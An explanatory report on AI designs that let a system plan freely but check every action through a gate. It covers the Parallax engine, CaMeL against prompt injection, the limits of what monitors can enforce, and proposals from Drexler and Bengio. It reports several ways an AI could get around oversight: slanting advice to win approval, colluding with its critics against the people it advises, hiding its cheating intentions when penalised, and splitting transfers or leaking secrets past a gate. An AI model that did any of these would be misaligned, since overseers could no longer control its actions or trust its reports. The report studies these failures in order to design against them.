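# Letting AI systems plan freely while checking only their actions

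## Planning, acting and the check between them

An AI system plans when it searches for a course of action, and executes the plan when it changes something outside itself, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a robot arm. One design principle leaves planning unrestricted but puts a check between the plan and its execution. Under this principle, an AI system that books travel may compare any flights and consider any way of reaching Lisbon, even an absurd or illegal one, but it cannot spend money until the check approves the payment.

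A plan is a sequence of steps, possibly with conditions ("if the morning flight is full, take the train"), chosen to bring about some result. The planner is the system that searches for plans and outputs one. The executor carries the plan out, and can be software, a machine or a person. The plan itself doesn't determine which, since a list of files to delete works equally well as input to a program or as a note to a colleague.

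A gate is a check that every action the planner proposes must pass before it takes effect. The policy is the rule the gate uses to allow or refuse each action. In a firm's accounts system, the gate might be the software that holds each outgoing payment, and the policy might allow payments under 500 euros to suppliers on an approved list. It helps to distinguish the gate from the policy because either can fail on its own. The gate might correctly enforce a bad policy, or payments might bypass the gate, in which case even a good policy doesn't help.

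### Tools, oracles and agents

Some planners play no part in executing their plans. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this central to a criticism he addressed to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) describes two programs, an agent and a tool, that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool gives a user a summary of the calculation, including the best action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes by such things as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings, or ignore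 it.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong illustrates the contrast with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would display both and people would choose the cure. Karnofsky thought tools far safer for reasons of this kind, but Armstrong doubts that the list would be so short or so easy to read.

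An oracle is narrower still. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, add that such a system can influence the world only through its user. They discuss Wolfram Alpha, an existing website that computes answers to typed questions, but think such products are poor models for the superintelligent oracles that worry safety researchers. "Oracle" can also mean a component that a larger system consults on one subject, such as algebra.

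Tools and oracles look much alike from outside, since both only display output on a screen. Karnofsky held that they differ internally. He read the literature on oracles as describing either a system with its own goals that people keep confined or one whose goal is to answer helpfully, whereas a tool in his sense has no goal. Whether a very capable planner could lack goals is a hard question, but the answer doesn't change what a gate can inspect.

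The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. Its example, Manus, can search the web, write software and make online purchases. An assistant that is told to reorder printer paper, finds a seller and pays is therefore an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly by its lack of supervision, as a system that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

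The three words describe ways of using a system at least as much as kinds of system. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on the show, so Karnofsky counts that use as an agent. The same program would have been a tool if it had displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

### Any thought, but not any action

Under this principle, the planner needs permission for its actions but not for its thoughts. "Thoughts" are everything it computes on the way to its output, including the plans it discards. "Actions" are anything it does that changes something outside itself, such as writing a file, sending a message or moving money.

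*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) gives a formal version of the first half of the principle, free planning. A simple learning agent maps observations directly to actions, O → A. The framework inserts a "latent reasoning space", Z, between them, making the path O → Z → A. Within Z the system can plan, reflect and check candidate sequences of actions without altering its environment. The principle then adds a gate after A, where the policy allows or refuses each proposed action, and the environment changes only if the action is allowed. No rules apply inside Z. The gate might still read the planner's reasoning as evidence about a proposed action, for example to check what a payment is for, but it would refuse only the action.

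Designs differ in how strictly they separate planning from acting. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) argues that the part of a system that reasons about actions must be structurally unable to execute them, with an independent validator between it and the part that can. A looser design lets one program both plan and execute actions, and relies on the surrounding software to stop each action for inspection.

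Planning and acting overlap, because a planner needs facts and fetching them is already an action, such as sending a query, opening a file or running a search. Karnofsky's answer was that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a small predetermined set of safe actions for collecting more. If further data would help, the tool reports that and explains why. In the terms used here, the policy permits certain reads in advance, and every other action waits to be checked.

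The line between planning and acting is also unclear at the other end, when the plan is finished. The plan has to be shown on a screen or in a document, and showing it changes the world, if only by changing what the reader thinks. Tool AI depends on counting this display as the end of the thinking rather than as an action. The slogan sounds natural because almost everyone counts it that way without noticing.

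### The reference monitor

The idea of letting a program compute freely and checking only what it accesses is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could keep strangers out, but they could not stop a legitimate user from writing a program that accessed someone else's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's recommendations on the problem. The central one was a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorized references. The list is in effect a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in each cell.

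Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it always be invoked, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it works. The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day and found that it fell short on each. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system to read or print anything. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the other two requirements, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and a number of attempts to break into it had succeeded.

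Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the second requirement into a general principle called "complete mediation": "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object, with a guard at its door. Two of their remarks apply directly to AI agents. First, designers like to save time by storing the result of an earlier check, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such shortcuts examined sceptically because the authority may have changed since. Second, the guard should refuse access when no rule applies, because somebody will soon complain about a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed for years.

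The principle for AI systems replaces Anderson's program with a planner and his reference with an action. In both cases, the approach is attractive because the monitor does not need to understand what the program or planner is doing internally, as long as it can observe every attempt to reach anything outside.

Anderson listed several protections that the reference monitor depends on but does not itself provide, including reliable identification of users, physical security and protected communication lines. Saltzer and Schroeder went further and warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

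### A product that waits for approval

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" that follows the principle closely. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in this mode the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the code until the user approves.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training page for engineers, includes a sample plan for letting customers look up the status of their claims on a website. The plan lists the three files involved, the order of work and the test that will show the job is done. The one risk it lists is that an existing system accepts at most 50 requests a second, so the new page must store results. Before accepting the plan, the engineer is supposed to ask which step is riskiest and what the change could break, and to correct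 the plan accordingly. Changes that the organisation classes as higher risk go to a technical lead or an architect.

The user can then approve the plan and still inspect each edit, send the agent back to planning, or approve the plan and hand the rest to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. With auto mode, the person checks the plan once and a machine checks the steps. This is close to the stored permission that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, although some checking of actions remains. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but on several of the company's subscription plans, sessions start in auto mode by default.

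Plan mode also has exceptions. The exploratory commands are actions that run during planning, usually after the reviewing model or the user has approved them, though a built-in set of read-only commands needs no approval. More importantly, edits are not blocked in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The training page's claim that the agent cannot edit files before approval is too strong for those sessions, where the agent is only instructed to plan first.

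### A bank that wants to lose less money

Checking only actions works well in software engineering, and less well in other work, because nearly everything an agent might do to a program is an edit or a command, and a check can hold either before it takes effect.

Suppose a bank has lost money for three quarters in a row, and its finance director asks an AI system how to cut the losses. The system can read the bank's accounts, loan files and customer records. It can also submit payment orders, each of which goes to a gate whose policy compares the payee, amount and purpose with what the bank has authorized. The system considers many possibilities without interference, including some that are ruthless and one or two that are illegal. It then produces a memo with its plan and a few payment orders.

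The plan can now affect the world in four ways, the obvious one being payment orders. For example, if the plan in the memo includes repaying an expensive loan early, the system submits the transfer. The gate holds the order, checks it against the policy, and approves or refuses it.

The bank's staff can also carry out the memo, which recommends closing eleven branches and calling in the loans of small firms that have missed a payment. If the managers agree and do this, they are the executor, and no software has acted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) makes the same distinction, observing that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

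A third route works even if nobody follows the advice. The memo goes to all the branch managers, and its explanation of why one branch should close includes the fact that the branch's largest borrower is about to default. That fact came from a file that only the credit committee may see. The managers learn it by reading the memo, whatever the bank decides about the branch.

The last route is a forecast in the memo that customers will withdraw a fifth of their deposits by the spring. The bank includes the figure in a public statement, and some customers who had not considered leaving read it and move their savings elsewhere.

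Of these four, only the payment orders pass through the gate. Even if the gate met all of Anderson's requirements, the memo would still reach its readers unchecked, because the gate inspects only payments.

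## What a check on actions guarantees

The bank's gate can offer a strong guarantee about the payment orders, because no order moves money without passing it, but it does nothing about the memo. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to extend this guarantee to every action an AI agent takes. Parallax, which Fokou published in April 2026, is a useful main example because it leaves the planner almost no powers.

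### A planner that cannot act

Fokou built OpenParallax, a working version of Parallax, as a personal assistant that runs on its user's computer. Its core is two processes, which are programs that the operating system runs separately, with no shared memory. The agent process holds the conversation and consults a language model, so all the planning happens there. It cannot open files, run commands or use tools. The engine process can do all of those things but keeps no record of the conversation.

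Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear out old invoices. The language model decides which files qualify, and the agent process sends the engine a request that gives the action type (deletion) and lists the files. If the request passes the engine's check, the engine saves a copy of the files, deletes them and reports back. If the request fails, the files stay where they are, and the agent process has no other way to access them.

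Fokou derives the design from four principles. One is cognitive-executive separation, which splits the two processes. Another, adversarial validation with graduated determinism, governs the check. The engine is designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the planner, and it settles each request by the most predictable method available. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. A request that no rule covers goes to a set of 37 danger patterns and a small trained classifier, and either can block it. Doubtful requests go to a second language model, and the few still in doubt go to the user. Fokou caps the number sent to the user because people who get too many start to approve them by reflex. The engine refuses a request if an error occurs at any stage or the user doesn't respond within five minutes.

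Information flow control deals with actions that are harmful because of the data in them. When the engine reads a file, it labels the content on a scale from public to restricted, and later actions that use the content inherit the label. The engine can then block restricted content from being sent over the network, no matter how many steps after the file was read. The last principle, reversible execution, explains the copy of the invoices. The engine saves whatever it is about to overwrite or delete so that the user can undo a mistake, although some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone this way.

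### Testing the engine without the planner

Asking an ordinary language model to do harm within this system reveals little about the engine. When Fokou tried this with three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models themselves refused every harmful request, whether the engine's checks were on or off. He therefore removed the planner and sent 280 harmful requests straight to the engine, as if an attacker had complete control of the planner.

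At its default settings the engine blocked 277 of the 280, or 98.9 percent, and allowed all 50 legitimate actions in a comparison set. At the strictest setting it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. All three misses at the default settings came from the second language model, which classified ambiguous actions as harmless. Fokou withholds the conversation from this model so that nothing in it can skew the check, but without the conversation the model often can't identify an action's purpose.

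The 98.9 percent figure probably overstates the engine's performance. After his testing exposed gaps in the first set of rules, Fokou added rules and 17 more danger patterns, and the published results come from the revised version. They show that an engine can be made to stop a known list of attacks, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has listed yet. The test also begins when an action reaches the engine, so it can't establish that the agent process is confined. OpenParallax checks that separately at every launch by having the agent process try several things that should be impossible, such as writing a file or reaching the engine's memory. If any attempt succeeds, the assistant doesn't start.

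### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee itself is easy to write down. Let a be an action, s the state of the world at the moment of the action, and P the policy. Let E(a, s, P) equal 1 if the policy allows that action in that state, and 0 if it does not. Then for every action a that takes effect in a state s,

E(a, s, P) = 1.

The formula does not include the planner's thoughts. Whether the planner reasons well, misreads the request or plots against its user, only actions the policy allows take effect.

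*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate built around almost the same formula: "Reasoning may explore arbitrarily; execution is constrained." The gate first translates each proposed action into a standard form, so that two differently worded requests to release the same software get the same answer. It then returns "permit", "defer" or "deny", and the action executes if and only if the answer is "permit". Deferred actions wait, for example for a person's approval, and then go through the check again.

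*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a version of the guarantee for agents that manage cloud computing. The proof is short because the paper defines the executor as a component that does nothing unless E equals 1. The guarantee depends mostly on four assumptions, namely that the check always gives the same answer to the same inputs, that the executor turns each approved request into one definite action, that nothing except the executor can change the system, and that the gate has all the information it needs to judge the request.

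In practice, the assumption that nothing bypasses the executor depends on who holds the passwords and keys. If the planner can reach even one forgotten password, the guarantee fails, however good the gate is. In He and Yu's design, only the part of the system that contains the gate holds the passwords and keys. In Fatmi's design, each tool rejects any request without a signed permit for that exact action. In his tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded.

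Conditions can also change between the check and the payment, so the result of the check may no longer hold "at the moment of the action". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, point out that evidence may expire, or that an approval may cover an earlier draft of the action. In their scheme, a favourable decision leads only to a single-use grant, and the system checks the conditions again when the executor redeems it. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to redeem the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded.

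Checking actions against a policy doesn't guarantee that the policy is right. Suppose the bank's policy permits early repayment of loans, and whoever wrote it forgot that one loan carries a large penalty for early repayment. If the system proposes to repay that loan, the gate permits it and the bank loses money, even though the guarantee holds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a passed check in their scheme doesn't establish that the request reflects what the person wanted, that the evidence is true or that the outcome will be good.

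He and Yu try to catch some of these errors by having the planner give a reason for each request, which the gate compares with measurements. If an agent asks to shut down a machine because its processor is overloaded, but the load is only 15 percent, the gate refuses. In a test with 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe, policy rules stopped 2,325 of the unsafe ones and this comparison stopped the other 175, whose stated reasons contradicted the measurements. If a planner had a bad plan but gave a true reason, its request would pass the comparison, and only the policy rules could stop it.

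### What the guarantee costs

A gate that refuses everything also satisfies the formula, so the guarantee alone doesn't show whether a system is worth using. Checking actions with rules adds little delay. He and Yu measured a median of 12.4 milliseconds per request, and Fatmi measured 2.24 milliseconds. In OpenParallax, a fixed rule takes less than a millisecond. The classifier and the second language model each take about two seconds, which a person would notice over a long task.

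Refused or abandoned work can be a much greater loss, as with CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. It targets prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen very little progress on the problem in two and a half years. In CaMeL, one language model plans from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the policy before any tool runs.

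*SecureClaw* (2026) reruns CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that sets agents 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel and also tests them under attack. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The comparison favours the researchers' own system, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so the exact size of the gap isn't very reliable.

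The general pattern looks more reliable, since other researchers found it too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a separate rerun in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its success at ordinary tasks collapsed. With the checks off, many attacks got through. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of several agents working together, reports a substantial loss of completed tasks when each agent runs under CaMeL. All three groups had their own designs to promote, but they agree that CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks completed.

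### Five transfers of 9,000

Suppose the bank's policy limits each transfer to 10,000 euros, and the system proposes five transfers of 9,000 euros, one after another. The gate allows each one because it is below the limit. The guarantee holds every time, but together the transfers move 45,000 euros. Whoever wrote the limit almost certainly wanted to prevent large sums from leaving, but the policy covers only single transfers, and a gate that keeps no record of past transfers could not enforce a limit on their total.

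The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total and enforcing a daily ceiling set by the policy. With a ceiling of 20,000, the first two transfers pass and bring the total to 18,000. The third would bring it to 27,000, so the gate blocks it. The running total becomes part of the state s in the formula. Fatmi provides for such policies and gives cumulative spending ceilings as an example.

The memory has to be shared and up to date. If two agents have separate gates with separate totals, they can move 36,000 between them. If two transfers arrive together and the gate checks both against the old total, both may pass. The gate therefore has to count each transfer as soon as it permits it.

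Parallax has no such memory apart from its data labels. The engine judges each action independently so that a long, persuasive conversation cannot loosen its checks. Fokou leaves analyzing whole sequences of actions to future work, and he relies on separate rate and resource limits to handle floods of individually legitimate actions.

Sums of money are easy to check because a running total is exact. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is normal work, but together they send salary data outside the company. The paper's gate monitors all the agents in a session, records the sensitive values it encounters, and checks later actions for them.

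On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, this gate stopped 96.59 percent of the unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96 percent of the safe ones. These detection rates are good, but they don't guarantee safety. The gate missed 3.41 percent of the unsafe actions, which matters if a single leak is a disaster. It can add up transfers without error, but recognising payroll data inside a rewritten report takes judgement. Its memory also covers only what passes the points where Chen and colleagues have installed a check.

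### Why reading is an action

OpenParallax treats reading a file as an action rather than as part of thinking, even though reading doesn't change the file. The agent process must ask the engine to open a file, and the engine's rules allow reading in the assistant's working folder but forbid opening files that hold passwords and keys.

One reason is that a search query reveals information to whoever receives it. If the bank's system searches the web for news of a borrower's insolvency, the search company learns that someone at the bank is worried about that borrower. Another is that a planner that has never opened the credit committee's file can't quote it in an email or a memo, so refusing the read protects the secret more reliably than inspecting everything the planner writes afterwards. A third is that material from outside can contain the kind of planted instructions that CaMeL was designed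 to resist.

OpenParallax makes one large exception. The agent process may contact the provider of its language model without the engine's approval, because the planning happens there. If the provider is an outside company, everything the model reads in order to plan leaves the user's computer unchecked.

### What no monitor can enforce

Better memory and better rules extend what a gate can do, but only up to a point. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out where that point lies for any monitor that watches a single run of a program and stops it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

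- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has become unacceptable, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable again, since the run might end there.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called "safety properties", an older computer science term for rules requiring that some bad thing never happens. The term isn't specific to AI safety. Schneider's theorem is that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. The theorem also covers gates that refuse one step and let the program try another, because allowing another try doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

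Many useful policies are safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether a read has happened. The daily ceiling on transfers is also a safety property, because the bad thing is the transfer that takes the total above 20,000. Basin et al. (2012) also classify access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

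A monitor can't, however, enforce a rule that a seller must deliver after the customer has paid. The seller never definitively breaks this rule, because the delivery might still come later. The monitor can block every other action until the seller delivers, but it can't make an idle seller deliver. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Similarly, the bank's gate can block a wrong payment but can't ensure that the system proposes the right one in time.

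Rules about secrets also fail, but because checking them requires comparing different runs of a program. Schneider had already noted this, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) built a general theory of such policies. In one of its examples, a program arbitrarily chooses whether to print 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it obeys the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always prints the secret, which breaks the rule.

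Suppose the secret is 1 and a monitor sees a program print 1. Either program could have done that. To tell the two apart, we need to know what each could have printed in other runs, where the secret was 0. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy of this kind a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Likewise, to tell whether the bank's memo gives away the borrower's coming default, we have to compare the memo with how it would have read if the borrower had been sound.

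A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Forbidding all messages after the program has read a secret file is a safety property that keeps the secret out of messages but also blocks harmless ones. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that allows nothing. Parallax's labels involve a similar trade-off but are less strict, because they depend on rules about file locations and text patterns. Fokou acknowledges that sensitive content matching none of these rules goes unlabelled, which leaves the engine no basis for stopping it.

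### What Parallax leaves out

Fokou also lists threats that Parallax does not try to stop. One is harmful text, such as a misleading answer, that the assistant writes without using any tool. Another is information that leaks through side channels, such as the time a language model takes to respond. He leaves both to the people who build the models. He also excludes cases where an assistant persuades its user to do something harmful by hand, because Parallax "cannot interpose between the agent's text output and the user's judgment".

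## Reasons for leaving planning unrestricted

People who favour free planning think a plan that is only written down is mostly harmless and often useful, which is a more positive reason for leaving text unchecked than Fokou's. They offer four arguments for this, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Harm needs an act

If Google Maps ranks a flooded road first, the driver sees a bad route, but the map doesn't move the car. Karnofsky based his case for tool AI on this separation between displaying a plan and acting on it. The user can "export or discard" whatever a tool displays, so a dangerous plan does no damage unless somebody carries it out.

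He also thought that a tool would have no reason to disguise a dangerous plan. It can calculate the best action and summarise the calculation without needing to bring about any outcome. It may rank a poor option first because it misunderstood a question, but not to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky argued that almost all software can run this way, because scoring the options and executing one are separate steps, and a programmer can leave out the second. He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence has the same structure. People could then use a tool to test a goal before giving it to an agent. In Armstrong's example, users who saw the plan to kill everybody would learn that they had stated the goal badly.

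The argument makes safety depend on someone discarding the bad plans. One commenter on Karnofsky's post mocked this with a short program that works out how to achieve peace on earth, reports the leading action and prompts the user to press Enter. In his 2012 reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute doubted that people could judge what a very capable tool showed them. Karnofsky himself expected some checks to disappear, because he thought people could stop reviewing some of a tool's proposals for collecting data once those proposals had proved reliable.

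### Limits on thought cost ability

A bank that wants to know how a thief could empty its accounts needs a planner that is free to plan the theft. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies similar reasoning to national defence. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he wants some AI systems to search for destructive strategies inside simulated wargames while competing systems look for ways to thwart them.

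Restricting an AI system's thinking can make it safer, but often by making it less capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions confining an AI's knowledge to one field and letting it plan only a short way ahead. Neither restriction would suit a bank trying to stay solvent for the next ten years, which takes long-term planning and knowledge of several fields.

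Drexler would rather control what happens to plans once they exist. He takes his model from human organisations, which keep large projects on course through authority, review and accountability, "not through controlling human thoughts and aspirations" (AI Prospects, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*). His design separates proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. At the bank, several planners would compete to propose ways of cutting the losses, and other systems would criticise the proposals. The directors would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate systems monitored the work and reported back.

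Most of the plans the AI systems propose would go unused, which is normal for systems that generate many outputs on request. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler recommends this arrangement for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

A planner might still slant its proposals to get them chosen. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this depends on what developers optimize advice for. Let V be what the bank gains if it carries out a plan, and p the probability that the directors accept the plan. If a refused plan gains nothing, an adviser optimized for results maximizes

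p × V,

while an adviser optimized for results on condition that the client accepts maximizes V alone.

Suppose closing branches would save 10 million euros, with a 40 percent chance that the directors agree, and a hiring freeze would save 5 million, with a 90 percent chance. The first adviser scores the closures at 4 million and the freeze at 4.5 million, so it recommends the freeze. It could score higher by recommending the closures and playing down the redundancies, if that raised the directors' chance of agreeing above 45 percent. The second adviser recommends the closures and gains nothing by playing down the redundancies.

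This works only if the second adviser treats the directors' acceptance of the plan as a choice, not as evidence about the bank's condition. If the directors would close branches only in a desperate year, the years in which they agree will look bad however good the plan is. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post raised this problem for tools in general, asking whether the program would draw conclusions about the world from people taking its advice. Drexler's own worry is that if developers measure success by market demand, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one.

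Separating the roles also fails if the planners and their critics cooperate against the people they advise. Drexler argues that such cooperation is fragile. It becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their training and objectives diverge, and as designers restrict which of them can communicate. A single honest critic can also expose the scheme. He argues that good engineering favours these conditions anyway, since a firm that wants reliable answers will seek independent opinions. The argument is plausible, but it comes from elementary game theory rather than experiments. He also allows one kind of large model to fill every role, and a firm that filled them all with copies of one model would lose much of the diversity his argument needs.

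### Visible bad plans are evidence

Suppose one of the bank system's discarded plans involved forging a director's signature. The plan would never reach the gate, which checks only proposed actions, but anyone who read it would have good reason to look harder at the system's other proposals. Training the system never to write such plans might remove that warning without removing the underlying tendency. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

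Developers' published rules give reasoning more latitude than answers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI acknowledged that a model's hidden reasoning may contain material that breaks the rules, for instance when the model considers an answer it should not give. OpenAI gave this as one reason for hiding the reasoning from users, along with competition. Users therefore don't see any warnings in the reasoning that reach OpenAI.

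Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but it should lead into the answer and reflect Claude's real reasons. Claude may therefore consider a bad idea, but it may not reason one way for show and then act for other reasons.

### A planner that wants nothing

Free planning would be much less worrying if the planner had no goals. Yudkowsky argued before 2012 that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted this and found it vague. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has since tried to design a very capable system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, the essay that launched his nonprofit, he compares the system to an idealized scientist and contrasts it with an actor trained to imitate or please people.

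LawZero divides agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and the means to affect the world. It aims to maximise intelligence while limiting the other two. Its approach centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main requirements for the Predictor's training.

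A language model that learns to continue human text may also pick up the drives of the people who wrote it. The Predictor would instead learn from records of who said what, an approach Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. If a chairman writes "our bank is sound", the data record that the chairman wrote this on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the bank is sound.

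The other requirement, consequence invariance, means training must never reward an answer for what happens after somebody receives it. Chatbot training often breaks this rule, because developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and a model can get approval through flattery. The Predictor learns only to match the probabilities that a careful reasoner would assign given the data.

Any agency comes from ordinary, auditable code around the Predictor. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), code proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds before it permits the patch. In this report's terms, the planner is in the code around the Predictor, and the gate uses the Predictor's forecast as evidence.

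Scientist AI goes further than Karnofsky's tool, because the gate also checks the answers. If h is the probability of some specified harm, its log-odds are log(h/(1 − h)). The system withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it stays silent > α,

where α is a threshold that people set. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the difference is about 0.7 in natural logarithms, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The design thus counts showing an answer as an action.

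Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors and that training does not reward them. However, they state what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it, and the proof does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest Predictor.

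Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the proof on 2 July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing power from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero had a theory by then but had not yet tested it at that scale.

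Critics have questioned whether predicting and acting are as distinct as the design requires. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it grades highest. Another replied that training matters more than labels, because a system trained for years on a company's share price will almost certainly learn to influence events, while a system graded only on the accuracy of its answers has much less reason to. The reply seems right about where a system's goals come from, but it doesn't address the user's goals. Bengio's team concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

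### Gwern's objection

Even if pure planners are safe, people may not want them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act will earn more and learn more than systems that only advise.

The economic argument is that customers want to reach their destination, and directions are a poor substitute. People are also slow. If a person's check takes up a fraction c of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/c times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The faster the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

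People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

He argues that a system needs less data to learn when it chooses that data itself. In one textbook problem, the number of labelled examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is a drop from roughly a thousand examples to ten. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed record. A file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, but a robot that keeps trying and adjusting will find one. An agent can also choose only to display its answer,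 as a tool does, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

Much of this is compatible with a gate. Many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the system, such as which part of an input to study longest or which examples to train on next. They change nothing outside it, so the principle does not restrict them. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself inside a computer. Gwern's argument is stronger for robots and laboratories, where the system has to act to learn, but a gate may still permit those actions.

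His point about speed also applies much more to human approval than to software checks, since the rule-based gates described earlier add hardly any delay. Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast decisions, such as trading and missile guidance, but thinks leaders will keep the slow ones, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. Bayesian Investor (2022) replies similarly about trading, arguing that a trading program can be limited to patterns in numbers while a separate process improves it, so its owner need not give a human-level AI an open-ended goal of making money.

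### Byrnes's reply

In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a 2019 reply to Gwern, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that people will be tempted to build agents but denies that this counts against oracles. He argues that every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe alternative, so at some point people will have to agree not to build something. In his view, they might as well stop at oracles, which could already provide most of what they want from advanced AI, including advice on building better oracles or safe agents.

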